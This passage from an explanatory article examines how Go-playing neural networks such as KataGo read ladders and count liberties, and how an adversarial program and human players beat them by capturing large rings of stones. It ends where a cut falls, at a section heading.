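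The patching result makes it unlikely that the later blocks play the ladder out after the early signal has flagged it. Du found other channels that preserve the positions of the stones all the way through the network. When Du copied channel 118 from the breaker board, those channels still encoded a board with no breaker. A later calculation that followed the chase from those positions would have found that the ladder works and restored the move. Instead, the output moved four fifths of the way to the wrong verdict, that the ladder fails, so any checking in the later blocks overturns little of the early signal.

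The rules-of-thumb account fits the evidence better, though not in its simplest form. It correctly predicts that the judgement gets worse on unfamiliar starting lengths, and it fits the scattered origins of the signal and the separate channels for each direction. But it also predicts that a decisive fact far away should have little effect and that no single component should matter much. In fact, a stone seven or eight points away determines the network's judgement, mostly through one channel.

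The remaining possibility is a general procedure, which would be the relay described in the last section, where each convolution passes a signal one point further along the diagonal. A relay would explain why the signal travels so fast and why it appears whether or not there is a ladder. It would not alone explain the trouble with starting lengths, since a stone on the diagonal is equally easy to find however long the chase has lasted. That trouble may come from the part of the network that recognises the chase. If so, the network detects stones on a diagonal in a fairly general way but recognises the start of a ladder in a much less general way. This is a guess, since nobody has yet worked out how the first four blocks produce the signal.

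Finding a stone on a diagonal is not reading if reading means examining future moves one by one. A defender of the network might reply that people who can read ladders do much the same when they look along a six-point band for breakers. But those people can also work through the moves when the shortcut is in doubt. For example, a white stone on the path that is itself about to be captured may fail to break the ladder. A player who follows the chase to that point will see this, while a detector that responds to any white stone there will still count it as a breaker.

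Positions of that kind would distinguish recognition from reading much better than Du's pairs do, because in Du's pairs the ladders that fail are the ones with a stone on the path. Uberdude's proposal to move the breaker one point at a time until it stops working would serve the same purpose.

### The contrast with chess

Leela Chess Zero provides better evidence of look-ahead, because Jenner and colleagues found traces of the future moves themselves. They also used patching, one square at a time, and compared each puzzle with a slightly altered board. They chose alterations that greatly affected the full network but hardly affected a weaker one, to screen out differences that a shallow rule would pick up. Patching the square where the player's following move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average at layer 10, enough to reduce a 50 percent probability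 to 13 percent. The largest effect among the unrelated squares averaged 0.55. Two layers later, one component carries information from that square back to the square of the first move, and setting a single number in it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Cruz found that when the network favoured two lines of play about equally, disturbing a later move in one line often pushed it towards the other. Look-ahead should produce this result, although Cruz grants that sophisticated pattern matching could too. The evidence also covers only short sequences of moves. Cruz's signal was already weak at the seventh move, counting both sides, while the ladders in Du's boards would take dozens of moves to reach the breaker.

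The later paper *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examined 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer of the chess network already favours the solution but the final output does not. Signs of look-ahead were nearly as clear in these puzzles as in those the network solves. Weakening the network's learned preference for safe play recovered 71.7 percent of the lost solutions. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) found future moves in an image generator trained to draw only its own next chess move. Probes predicted the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up better from the generator's activations than from a description of the board that included the correct first move. The equivalent test in Go would be to predict, from activations along the diagonal, which colour will occupy each point later in the chase. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer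 in Board Games* (2024) trained a simpler probe on frozen Go networks to predict only whether the chased group escapes.

### Go networks against exact solutions

Patching can show how a network reaches a judgement, but not how often the judgement is right. To measure that, researchers need positions whose correct answers are known for certain. Some Go endgames qualify because the remaining fights don't affect each other, so a program can solve each one separately and combine the results. Husna and Müller (2025) used such a solver in *Analysing KataGo* to check KataGo's moves with and without search.

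Their hardest test was a set of 22 puzzles from a book on the mathematics of Go endgames. White moves first in each and wins by half a point, but only with perfect play. They also used modified versions with clear walls of safe stones between the fights, 126 positions from perfectly played continuations, and 371 positions built from parts of one puzzle. The table gives the share of positions in which KataGo chose a winning move, averaged over five runs.

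| Positions | 6-block network alone | 6-block, 100 visits | 18-block network alone | 18-block, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 original puzzles | 40% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| 22 modified puzzles | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| 126 from perfect play | 78.4% | 84% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| 371 from parts of a puzzle | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

On the original puzzles, searching with 100 visits raised the larger network's score by about 15 percentage points. It raised the smaller network's score by less than 4, because that network guides the search less well. The high scores in the bottom rows partly reflect easier questions, since many of those positions have between four and ten winning moves, while the puzzles have one or two. There are only 22 puzzles, so each one changes the score by about 4.5 points.

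Husna and Müller then doubled the search ten times, up to 102,400 visits. The smaller network improved steadily but reached only about 60 percent on the two sets of puzzles. The larger one improved at first and then got worse. In one puzzle, KataGo found a winning move after about 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one with further search. In another, the only winning move is K1, on the edge of the board. The search explored K1 somewhat at first and then less, and after 25,600 visits nearly all further visits went to F11, which loses.

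In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes search as a way to check whether the network's initial judgment was wrong. The check fails in these puzzles because the network gives winning and losing moves similar values, and averaging those values cannot distinguish the moves.

These mistakes are small by the standards of ordinary play. In matches against the solver, KataGo with 500 visits kept its win in 90.8 percent of the games started from the perfect-play positions. In positions from perfect play where one move clearly gains the most, the larger network alone found a winning move 92.6 percent of the time but the best move only 82.4 percent of the time. Training on wins and losses does little to teach a network the small differences between moves that all win.

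A ladder is a fight over whether stones live or die. Life-and-death problems, which ask for the one move that saves or kills a group, are therefore closer to it than endgame puzzles, which test fine counting. In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave KataGo 600 life-and-death problems as a reference point for a test of language models. With 200 visits and four moves to choose from, KataGo solved 97 percent of the easy problems, 75 percent of the medium ones and 58 percent of the hard ones. When it could play anywhere, the scores fell to 49, 46 and a little over 40 percent.

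KataGo plays to win the whole game, so it may leave the local fight alone if a move elsewhere looks bigger, and the benchmark counts this as an error. The fall therefore need not mean that KataGo misread half the easy problems. The figures with four choices avoid this difficulty, though KataGo was also used to help check the benchmark's answers. KataGo always had 200 visits, so the results do not separate the network's judgement from what the search added.

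*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) separates reading from recognition in individual problems. Its solver has to prove its answer, so it searches until the group has two eyes, or is equally safe, whatever the opponent plays. To keep the search manageable, it works out which points the result depends on and ignores enemy moves elsewhere. Guided by a small 5-block network, it solved 83 of 106 problems from a well-known problem book within five minutes each.

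The network was badly wrong in some of the problems it helped to solve. In one, Black has to let White capture several stones, then capture back on the points this leaves empty, a rare technique called *ishinoshita* ("under the stones"). The network valued one position on the way to the solution at 0.99 for White, close to certainty, although Black wins it. The search still found the proof, after examining 46,557 positions. In another problem, where White has to sacrifice three stones in the corner, the network valued the position after the correct first move at 0.99 for Black. The search gradually moved that estimate to −0.95. Shih and his co-workers suspect that such patterns were too rare in the training data, and Du explains the long ladders the same way.

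An amateur 6-dan player picked these examples because they were interesting, so we can't use them to estimate how often the network errs. The 5-block network is also far weaker than KataGo's. But the examples do show how search can correct a confident mistake. The solver's lines ended in positions where the rules alone settle whether the group lives, and those certain results replaced the network's guesses. In Husna and Müller's hardest puzzles, KataGo kept averaging its network's guesses. A ladder also ends in a certain result, capture or escape, but the search has to follow the chase to the end to reach it.

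## KataGo's ladder and liberty inputs

A short program can follow a ladder to its end without a neural network. KataGo runs such a program on every position that its network evaluates and gives the network the result along with the stones. It does the same with liberties, which networks often miscount on large groups. The network then only has to learn what a working ladder or a shortage of liberties is worth.

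### Before KataGo

AlphaGo's inputs already included the liberties of each group and the outcome of a ladder search, according to a passage from its paper quoted in the thread that MikeKyle started. AlphaGo Zero and then Leela Zero left these inputs out, but David Wu brought them back for KataGo after trying several other ways to teach a network about ladders.

Wu, who posts online as lightvector, ran these experiments in 2017 and 2018 on small networks that predicted the moves of strong human players. *GoNN* reports that a network trained only to identify the groups that a ladder can capture learned the task easily. Three or four residual blocks were enough for ladders of about ten points, which is nearly as far as so few convolutions can reach. At the limit of that range, the network's confidence in a working ladder fell from over 95 percent to about 70 percent. Four blocks contain eight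 convolutions, while a ten-point ladder takes about 40 moves, so the network cannot have read the ladder at one move per convolution. A single pass can therefore judge many ladders by some shortcut if the network is trained specifically to identify them.

Learning ladders alongside move prediction was much harder. When Wu added ladder prediction to the training, the network learned short forced captures, but it learned long ladders well only when the ladder task was weighted so heavily that move prediction got worse. Wu also built a block that carries information along the diagonals. It greatly helped networks trained on ladders alone, but a network trained on human moves did not use it to learn ladders. Wu suspected that the games contain too little evidence, because strong players seldom start a ladder that fails or try to escape one that works.

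Supplying the answer as an input worked better than either method, and the network then handled most ladders correctly. In some test positions it still tried to escape from a ladder that the input marked as working. Professionals rarely get into such positions, so the data contained few examples of them. Wu expected self-play to remove these errors quickly.

### What the network receives

Wu lists 18 grids of zeros and ones for KataGo.

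| Number of grids | Points marked |
|---|---|
| 1 | points on the board (the same network plays on smaller boards) |
| 2 | stones of the player to move; stones of the opponent |
| 3 | stones with one, two or three liberties |
| 1 | points where the rule against repetition forbids a move |
| 5 | each of the last five moves |
| 3 | stones that a ladder can capture now, one turn ago and two turns ago |
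| 1 | points where a move catches the opponent in a ladder |
| 2 | areas where each player is safe even without answering any more moves |

The network also receives ten numbers about the game as a whole, such as White's point bonus and the rules on suicide. No grid marks groups with four or more liberties.

This list dates from 2020. Later networks use the seventh version of the format, which keeps the liberty and ladder grids. That version was still in use in 2026, when sanderland's *vibego b7c106nbt* described a small network that uses 14 of its grids and was trained to imitate one of KataGo's 18-block networks.

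### How the solver decides a ladder

Wu's earlier project contains a readable version of the solver in the file *board.py*. The solver starts from a group with one or two liberties and tries moves for the attacker and defender in turn.

1. On the attacker's turn, the ladder has worked if the group has one liberty, since the attacker can fill it. It has failed if the group has three or more. If there are two, the attacker tries filling one of them.
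2. On the defender's turn, the group has escaped if it has two or more liberties, because the attacker's last move did not give atari. If it has one, the defender tries extending onto it, and also tries capturing any neighbouring attackers that are in atari.
3. If any reply lets the group escape, the solver takes the attacker's move back and tries the other liberty. The ladder works if the attacker always has a move that succeeds against every reply.

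The solver uses a shortcut to rule out most of the attacker's wrong moves before trying them. In the ladder against the white stones on D4 and E4, F4 has three empty neighbours, enough for White to escape by playing there, so the solver never tries E5 for Black. After White extends to E5, the same test leaves only E6 for Black, and the pattern repeats up the diagonal.

Each side therefore has only one move to try at each step until the chase nears the edge, so the solver reaches the capture after trying little more than the ladder's 57 moves. For each move, it only has to place a stone and update liberty counts, which a Go program must do anyway to apply the rule of capture. By contrast, a visit in KataGo's search normally requires a full pass through the network, and thousands of visits may not reach the end of the same ladder.

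Captures can make the tree branch, and the PSPACE-hard ladders of Crâşmaru and Tromp rely on them, but those ladders are artificial constructions. The solver also avoids a common complication, the ko, in which the two sides could keep recapturing a single stone if the rules did not forbid immediate repetition. When the attacker's move leaves a ko, the solver counts the group as escaped. The result of a ko depends on threats elsewhere on the board, and according to the code comments, a ladder that needs a ko should not count as working.

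### From the board to the grids

A companion file, *model.py*, turns the solver's results into inputs. It checks every group with one or two liberties. For a group with one liberty, the defender moves first. For a group with two, the attacker moves first, regardless of whose turn it is in the game.

Suppose Black has stones on C4, D3 and E3 and has just played D5, which puts the white stone on D4 in atari. White extends to E4, and it is Black's turn. The rest of the board is empty. The grids for stones, liberties and ladders then contain the following marks.

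| Grid | Points marked |
|---|---|
| Own stones | C4, D3, D5, E3 |
| Opponent's stones | D4, E4 |
| One liberty | none |
| Two liberties | D4, E4 |
| Three liberties | C4, D5 |
| Capturable in a ladder now | D4, E4 |
| Capturable one turn ago | D4 |
| Capturable two turns ago | D4 |
| Move catches the opponent | F4 |

The black stones on D3 and E3 form a group with four liberties, so they appear in none of the liberty grids. The two history grids mark only D4 because White had not yet played E4.

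If White has another stone on Q15 from the start, the ladder fails. The liberty grids stay the same, but all four ladder grids are now empty. The distant stone therefore changes the input on D4, E4 and F4, and the first convolution can use that information without a signal having to travel down the diagonal.

The history grids matter when a ladder has just changed. Suppose Black leaves the two white stones and plays elsewhere, and White replies at Q15. The current ladder grid is now empty, but the grid from one turn ago still marks D4 and E4. The network can learn from this difference that White's last move broke a ladder and that Black may need to respond.

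### What the inputs are worth

Wu measured the value of KataGo's Go-specific knowledge by training a version without it for about two days. This version still received the stones, the previous moves and the rules as input, but not the liberty, ladder and safe-area grids. It also lacked a number based on the board size and White's bonus, and two small optimisations that shorten the end of the game. On the experiment's own scale, it was rated 1168, against 1329 for the full version after the same amount of self-play. The 161-point gap means the full version would win about 72 percent of games between them.

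Without these inputs, KataGo needed about 1.55 times as much self-play to reach a rating of 1168. Removing global pooling had a similar effect, with a factor of 1.60.

Wu removed the ladder inputs together with the others, so their share of the difference is unknown. The liberty grids alone could account for a large part of it, since they help in every close fight, while most games contain few long ladders. The ratings also come from whole games and do not show how often either version misjudged a ladder. The runs lasted only two days, and the advantage might shrink with longer training, since Leela Zero's 40-block network learned to tell xela's two ladders apart without any ladder input. To isolate the effect of the ladder inputs, someone would have to remove only those four grids and test both networks on a set of ladders.

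The best evidence on ladders themselves is Wu's experience. In the 2019 forum thread *Some Questions about Lizzie/LZ*, Wu wrote that KataGo with the ladder inputs never mishandled common ladders, as far as Wu could tell. A program without them may read a ladder correctly in one line of play and then have to solve it again in dozens or hundreds of others, because the search does not carry the result across. KataGo's solver also repeats the work, but it takes so little computation that the repetition hardly matters.

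### Ladders that have not started yet

The ladder grids describe the position under evaluation and the two positions before it. If a ladder starts several moves later, the solver cannot mark it until the search reaches that point. Before then, the network has to predict it.

The 20-block KataGo network that missed the cut at G2 in Uberdude's game had the ladder inputs too. The solver only tries moves on the chased group's liberties and captures by the defender, so the grids could show that the ladder failed but not mark a distant move that would make it work. The grids also don't mark the empty points where a new stone would break a working ladder. In MikeKyle's thread, Mike Novack noted that a possible ladder turns many distant moves into threats. KataGo's network still has to find those moves without help from these inputs.

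In December 2021, forum member sunshower posted an example of this error in *KataGo Ladder Blindness*. The position came from a game against Leela Zero about six months earlier. KataGo's highest-rated 40-block network at the time chose a losing move after more than 500,000 playouts because it relied on a ladder a few moves later that did not work. An older 40-block network, the last one trained before volunteers took over, had no trouble with the position. sunshower asked whether further training might be creating new blind spots.

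Wu replied that the networks were misreading a ladder-breaking tactic deep in the variation. Wu called this "not exactly a blind spot, just some misreading", and would see whether the position could serve as a training example. "Misreading" is a reasonable description of an error that more search could in principle correct, though half a million playouts had not been enough. The position shows that a network can get stronger overall and still lose a correct judgement, even with the ladder inputs. It doesn't show that the newer networks were worse at ladders in general, since the older network may have preferred another move for reasons unrelated to the ladder.

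The inputs can also discourage useful reading. In a well-known game, Lee Sedol played out a broken ladder against Hong Chang-sik and came out ahead. Chasing a group that will escape can be correct if the forcing moves kill another group on the far side of the board. Wu found that KataGo was worse at solving such positions with the ladder inputs, because the network learns that a failing ladder is usually bad and the search then spends fewer visits on the chase. A program that can't tell whether the ladder works is more likely to search the chase. Wu accepted the tradeoff because ordinary ladders are at least a hundred times more common than these positions.

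### Counting the liberties of large groups

Leela Zero has no liberty inputs, and it sometimes cannot tell that a large group is in atari, or that a particular move would put it in atari. Users collected examples in issue 877 on the project's GitHub page, and Wu discussed them in a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023), Du's report on the ladder experiments. Wu thinks the networks have learned heuristics on top of heuristics instead of a general method of counting, and that these heuristics nearly always work but fail in some cases that are too rare for training to correct.

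Wu also doubts that a network would learn to count literal liberties. Strong players care more about how many moves a capture would actually take. For example, capturing a group with two liberties takes three moves if one liberty is an eye and the opponent must make a connection before safely filling the other. The number can also depend on which enemy group is in the race. Training a network to win games encourages it to estimate this number, but only weakly encourages it to count the literal liberties of a sprawling forty-stone group correctly.

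Wu wrote in 2019 that, as far as Wu could tell, the liberty inputs entirely removed blind spots for shortages of liberties. Blind spots remained for clever tactical moves and for whether groups were alive. When Bill Spight asked whether the inputs also improved the handling of ladders, Wu said they made no significant difference, because the groups in a ladder are small at first and networks count the liberties of small groups well. The difficulty in ladders is recognising that a stone far away across empty points matters.

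The liberty inputs mark only groups with three or fewer liberties, which are already close to capture. If two large groups with eight and seven liberties are racing to capture each other, neither is marked. The network has to estimate who is ahead until the search has filled enough liberties for the inputs to mark a group. A cyclic group with four or more liberties is also unmarked.

### Which flaws a program can fix

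Giving the network the answer as an input works only if someone knows what the network gets wrong and can write a program that computes the right answer fast enough to run on every position. Ladders and liberties meet both conditions. Go teachers know that ladders depend on distant stones, and a program can find the exact answer in a few dozen simple steps.

Life and death is well known too, but only a small part of it can be computed quickly. KataGo's two safe-area grids mark groups that survive even if their owner never answers another move. The six-stone corner group with two eyes qualifies, but many living groups depend on their owner's replies. The exact solver that Shih and colleagues built handles such groups, but it failed to solve 23 of 106 textbook problems within five minutes each, which is far too slow to run at every step of a search. By contrast, KataGo's developers had no reason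 to write a special check for cyclic groups until a program trained to beat KataGo began winning with them.

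## Cyclic groups and the program trained to exploit them

KataGo had been public for more than three years before anyone discovered how badly it judges rings of stones. Many professionals and amateurs used it to analyse their games, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had used this weakness to win. Their team, from MIT, UC Berkeley and the research group FAR AI, found it in late 2022 by training a second program solely to beat KataGo. They call that program the adversary and KataGo the victim.

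### What counts as a cyclic group

A cyclic group is a group whose stones form a large closed ring around enemy stones. You can start at one stone and follow the connected stones around the ring back to it without reversing direction.

Suppose Black has a ring of twenty stones along the border of a rectangle seven points wide and five high, with corners at G8 and N12. White fills the inside except for two eyes at J10 and L10, so the thirteen white stones there are alive. A living white wall surrounds the ring, with a gap of one point between them. The ring's 24 liberties all lie in that gap, which is too narrow for Black to make an eye. The ring is therefore dead, and White can capture it by filling the liberties one by one.

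If a white stone replaces the black one on K12, the other nineteen black stones are still a single group, because they connect the other way round, but the chain now has two ends. It has 23 liberties and is just as dead as before. To a human player the two positions are nearly the same. Wu found that KataGo consistently misjudged positions with a closed ring but had no trouble with similar positions in which the surrounding stones did not link back to themselves.

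Eight black stones around one empty point also form a closed ring, but it encloses only Black's own eye. Such small rings are extremely common, and networks handle them well. Large rings that are not already safe for some other reason are rare. Wu guesses that they occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, and says that a notable case comes up in professional play every few years and usually makes the Go news.

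### A game against KataGo

*Game analysis*, a page on the project's website, presents a typical game with comments by Kellin Pelrine, a team member and 6-dan amateur. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move, and the adversary played White with 600.

White's opening was poor. By move 9 KataGo, playing Black, estimated its chance of winning at above 90 percent, and Pelrine thought a strong human would also have had a large advantage. At move 20 White began to build a small group in one quarter of the board, in a shape called a square four. The two-by-two space inside is too small to divide into two eyes, so players normally count such a group as dead. Elsewhere White played mostly on the second and third lines, close to the edge, and left the centre to Black. Pelrine suspects that this helped White later, because a program that is already strong in an area can safely ignore many moves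 there.

At move 74 White started using the "dead" stones. A group without two eyes is dead only while the stones around it are safe, and the black stones around this one were not connected to the rest of Black's position. Over more than a hundred moves, White surrounded these black stones from outside, while Black's chain looped around the white stones and connected to itself in the top left.

Until White's 189th move, Black could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. Pelrine thought that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found a saving move. KataGo played elsewhere, and after move 189 the ring could not escape. The game lasted another 109 moves, and White won by 83.5 points.

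In such games KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game and then collapses, often one move before the adversary captures the ring. By then KataGo's liberty inputs, which mark groups with three or fewer liberties, would normally have marked the ring for a turn or two, so the network misjudges the ring for a while even when it has the correct liberty count.

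The estimate can collapse more than once. In another game on the same page, KataGo had White and searched 4,096 visits per move. Its estimated chance of winning was 91 percent at move 248, less than 1 percent at move 250 and more than 99 percent at move 254. The estimate fell below 1 percent again at move 266, returned to 99 percent at move 268 and dropped for good at move 272, one move before the capture. The two sides were fighting a ko, which makes the outcome harder to read, but a program that had read the fight correctly would not keep switching between near-certain victory and near-certain defeat. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident.

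### How the adversary learned

The adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, which did not learn from its losses, rather than against itself. The researchers trained the adversary only on positions where it was the adversary's turn, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights directly. The adversary could only make legal moves. The adversary's network started from random weights and was smaller than KataGo's, with 6 blocks and 96 channels compared with 40 blocks and 256 channels.

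The team's first adversary had beaten KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, so they patched KataGo to prevent this and trained a new adversary against the patched version.

Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search chooses the opponent's moves the same way it chooses the program's own, but the adversary's search samples them from KataGo's policy. Suppose one black move would save the ring, and KataGo's policy gives that move a probability of 1 percent. An ordinary search would find the move and abandon the trap. The adversary's search includes it in only about 1 of every 100 lines through that position, so it rates the trap highly.

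This models KataGo as if it played without search, so it underestimates a victim that searches. The researchers also built a version that runs KataGo's full search at each of its turns, but this multiplies the computation by the number of visits the victim uses. In five games that the adversary had lost from a winning position, the full-search version found the right move each time, though in one of them it needed to simulate 100,000 visits.

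A network with random weights would lose every game against a strong KataGo and have little to learn from. The adversary therefore began by playing against an early 6-block KataGo network without search, and moved on to a stronger version whenever it won more than half its games. After eleven versions it had reached the strongest network of the time. The researchers then increased that network's search from 2 visits per move to 131,072 and raised the win rate required to advance from half to 75 percent.

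The whole run took about 2,223 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor. KataGo's own training took at least 15,881 days, so the adversary used about 14 percent as much computation. It played only about a million games, less than 2 percent of KataGo's total, but each game against a victim with deep search required a lot of computation. A version of the adversary from about halfway through this computation already won 94 percent of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

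The adversary learned other attacks before it learned to exploit rings. Pelrine looked at games from different stages of training and found no consistent strategy early on, only captures of groups whose liberties KataGo had misjudged. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was regularly getting KataGo to build a large group that was short of liberties and surrounded by kos and single stones in atari. This group was sometimes a ring but more often not. The method beat KataGo's network without search but almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps the adversary relied mostly on rings, but it began to beat KataGo consistently with search only near 500 million. KataGo's networks therefore had trouble with large groups in general, but rings were the case that search failed to correct.

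### What search can and cannot repair

The table shows how often the adversary won. It used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | original | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | original | 50 | 72% |

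The win rates in the last two rows are less certain because each comes from 50 games. Their 95 percent confidence intervals are about 69 to 91 percent and 58 to 84 percent, so the drop between them could be due to chance. To finish the games in a reasonable time, the researchers also split KataGo's search at ten million visits into 1,024 parallel threads, which makes it somewhat weaker than the same number of visits on one thread. Still, it is clear that the win rate fell from 100 percent and that the adversary won most games even at ten million visits. That much search takes over an hour per move on a good home computer and is more than a hundred times what ELF OpenGo used against professionals.

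The games are rarely close. *Cyclic attack*, another page on the project's website, lists the results of eight games against KataGo at ten million visits. The adversary won six, by between 89.5 and 167.5 points, and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5. It gives up most of the board to set the trap and has almost nothing left if the trap fails.

Search normally corrects a network's mistake by playing on until the position becomes clear. With a ring, the position may not become clear until the capture, because the value output can rate the ring as safe almost to the end. Until then, black moves that save the ring and white moves that close in on it all look like wasted turns, so the policy is likely to give them low probabilities.

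The rough model used earlier for ladders also gives an estimate here. Suppose the capture takes eight moves and the policy gives each a probability of 0.2. The share of visits that follow the line to its end is then 0.2^8, or about 26 in ten million. If each probability is 0.1, the share is less than one in ten million. By contrast, about 148,000 visits in ten million would reach the end of a 40-move ladder in which each correct move has a probability of 0.9. These probabilities are only illustrative, but they show how a short sequence can be harder to find than a long one if its moves look pointless.

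Wang and colleagues tested how much search KataGo would have needed to find a winning move. Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each where it could still have won. KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000. More search helped, but these games came from an earlier adversary that had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits.

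The final adversary set longer traps. In 25 of the earlier adversary's wins, the fastest capture took an average of 6.4 moves from KataGo's last chance to save the game. In 25 of the final adversary's wins against KataGo at ten million visits, it took 8.4. The researchers also took five positions from games KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and let it search a billion visits in each. It still chose a losing move in all five. They picked these positions because KataGo had failed in them, so the test doesn't measure how often a billion visits would fail overall. It does show that KataGo can't avoid some of the traps with any amount of search practical in a game.

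### A champion-beater that loses to beginners

The adversary beats KataGo in 97.3 percent of games at 4,096 visits, which corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points. Wang and colleagues put KataGo's rating at about 4,500 with only 512 visits, so if the adversary were simply a stronger player, its rating would be above 5,100, far beyond any human.

In fact it plays like a beginner. According to *Human games*, also on the project's website, Tony Wang, the study's first author and a novice at Go, beat it by 65.5 points with White and by 36.5 with Black. The team also let the public play it for a month on the KGS Go server. After more than 2,300 games its rank was about 17 kyu. (Kyu ranks count down from about 30 for complete beginners to 1, and the dan ranks of stronger amateurs count up from there.)

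A novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo would easily beat the novice. General playing strength cannot explain this, so the adversary must be winning because of something about KataGo that the novice does not share. The comparison is imperfect because the adversary's search modelled its opponent as KataGo even when it played humans. The researchers doubt that a better model would have changed the results much, because the adversary often did poorly even against other versions of KataGo.

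Odd play alone doesn't beat KataGo either. The researchers wrote simple programs that played random moves, stayed near the edge, filled the board in a spiral or mirrored the opponent's moves. None did well against KataGo with at least 4 visits, or against the patched version even without search.

The adversary's wins and losses also suggest that it relies on rings. On smaller boards it won only at 12 by 12 and above, the same sizes at which it built rings. Pelrine examined ten of its losses and found a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, in every one. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring but let it escape, partly because its search did not predict that KataGo would defend. In the other six, KataGo broke out, though its moves could also have been ordinary tidying up in a won game.

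### Other programs and human attackers

Wang and colleagues then played the adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 percent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 percent). Leela Zero searched up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo 80,000. At these settings, both usually beat KataGo with 128 visits. The adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies, so its opponents' moves often differed from its predictions.

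In a comment on the 2023 essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang calculated that a player who won 3.5 percent of games against the human world number one would have an Elo rating of about 3,245, within the world's top 250. The adversary loses to novices, yet it won a few percent of its games against programs stronger than any human, and it did so by capturing rings.

Wu also entered test positions by hand into Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and another open program, MiniGo. All three misjudged rings as badly as KataGo did. These tests are better evidence of a shared flaw than the match results, because they don't depend on whether the adversary can steer an unfamiliar opponent into building a ring. Wu thinks the adversary won less often against the other programs mainly because it had not trained against them.

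A person can use the method too. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. The method is simple in outline but requires real skill at Go.

1. Build a small group inside the area that the program is likely to control, and let the program surround it.
2. Surround the program's surrounding stones, loosely at first.
3. Fill their liberties while the program plays elsewhere, and make sure of capturing them before it defends.
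4. Hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

In one game against KataGo with 100,000 visits per move, Pelrine had the inner group in place by move 36. At move 95 he reached a position where KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in its own ring. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210. He also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits and won six of nine games against it at 4,096.

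On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest program on the server at the time. He also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the program had enough points elsewhere. He then gave it a head start of three, five and nine extra stones and won each time. With nine extra stones, a human professional would beat practically any opponent. In that game his encirclement had so many holes that the program could easily have lived inside it or captured important stones, but it did neither.

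*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that other players have since used rings to beat the programs Sai and Fine Art. It also notes that a DeepMind team separately trained a program to exploit a copy of AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero. It concludes that the whole AlphaZero approach is intrinsically vulnerable. Wu's tests support this for rings, at least in convolutional networks trained by self-play. Wu did not know whether other kinds of network would share the flaw.

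### Is "superhuman" still the right word?

The original title of the 2023 essay was even stronger, stating that Go had been "un-solved". Readers objected that Go on a full-sized board had never been solved, because its result under perfect play is unknown. The author changed the title but kept the main argument, that a program is not superhuman if strong amateurs can reliably beat it.

One commenter replied that the credit belonged largely to a machine, because humans were carrying out a strategy found by another program with between 7 and 14 percent as much training as KataGo. Engadget's headline, *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, divides the credit similarly. The essay's author compared the human players to a chess player who prepares for an opponent with a computer and then wins with what it found. He argued that players win by knowing things their opponents don't,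 and that the score is the same wherever the knowledge came from.

The commenter then imagined someone who queried a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a weakness, and asked whether that person would really have beaten Carlsen. The essay's author answered that nobody could memorise a whole tree of winning moves, so the player would have to learn a general idea and apply it to new positions, which is what chess skill consists of. He also doubted that Carlsen has any weakness that a generally weak player could exploit.

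Pelrine's games support the author's first point. He adapted the idea to different programs and to boards where he started far behind, without a list of moves to repeat. But a frozen network is an unusually easy target because it makes the same mistake until someone retrains it, whereas a human champion who lost fourteen games to the same trick would start to avoid it. KataGo's developers began this retraining in December 2022, so Pelrine's results describe the networks of that time.

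Wang, Gleave and their colleagues still call these programs superhuman, by which they mean strength in ordinary games. They treat robustness against an opponent who looks for weaknesses separately. People are still weaker than the programs in ordinary games. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, but only with a two-stone head start, which Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values at about 17 points. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns. Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that many in the Go world had thought even one win would be a success, and that he won the deciding game by avoiding fights and holding on to territory.

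The best player in the world needed two extra stones to beat these programs in an ordinary match, while an amateur who knew how to exploit cyclic groups could give them nine stones and still win. The programs were not superhuman in the sense that no person could reliably beat them. Their ratings did not reflect this weakness because the rating games almost never contained a large ring.

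## Why a ring of stones is judged safe

David Wu proposes that the networks count a group's liberties or eyes by passing a running total from stone to stone. In a ring, the total returns to the stone where it started and the same liberties or eyes are counted again, so a dead group can appear to have plenty of liberties or two eyes. Wu inferred this from how networks judge test positions. Nobody has found the procedure inside a network.

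### Passing a count along a chain

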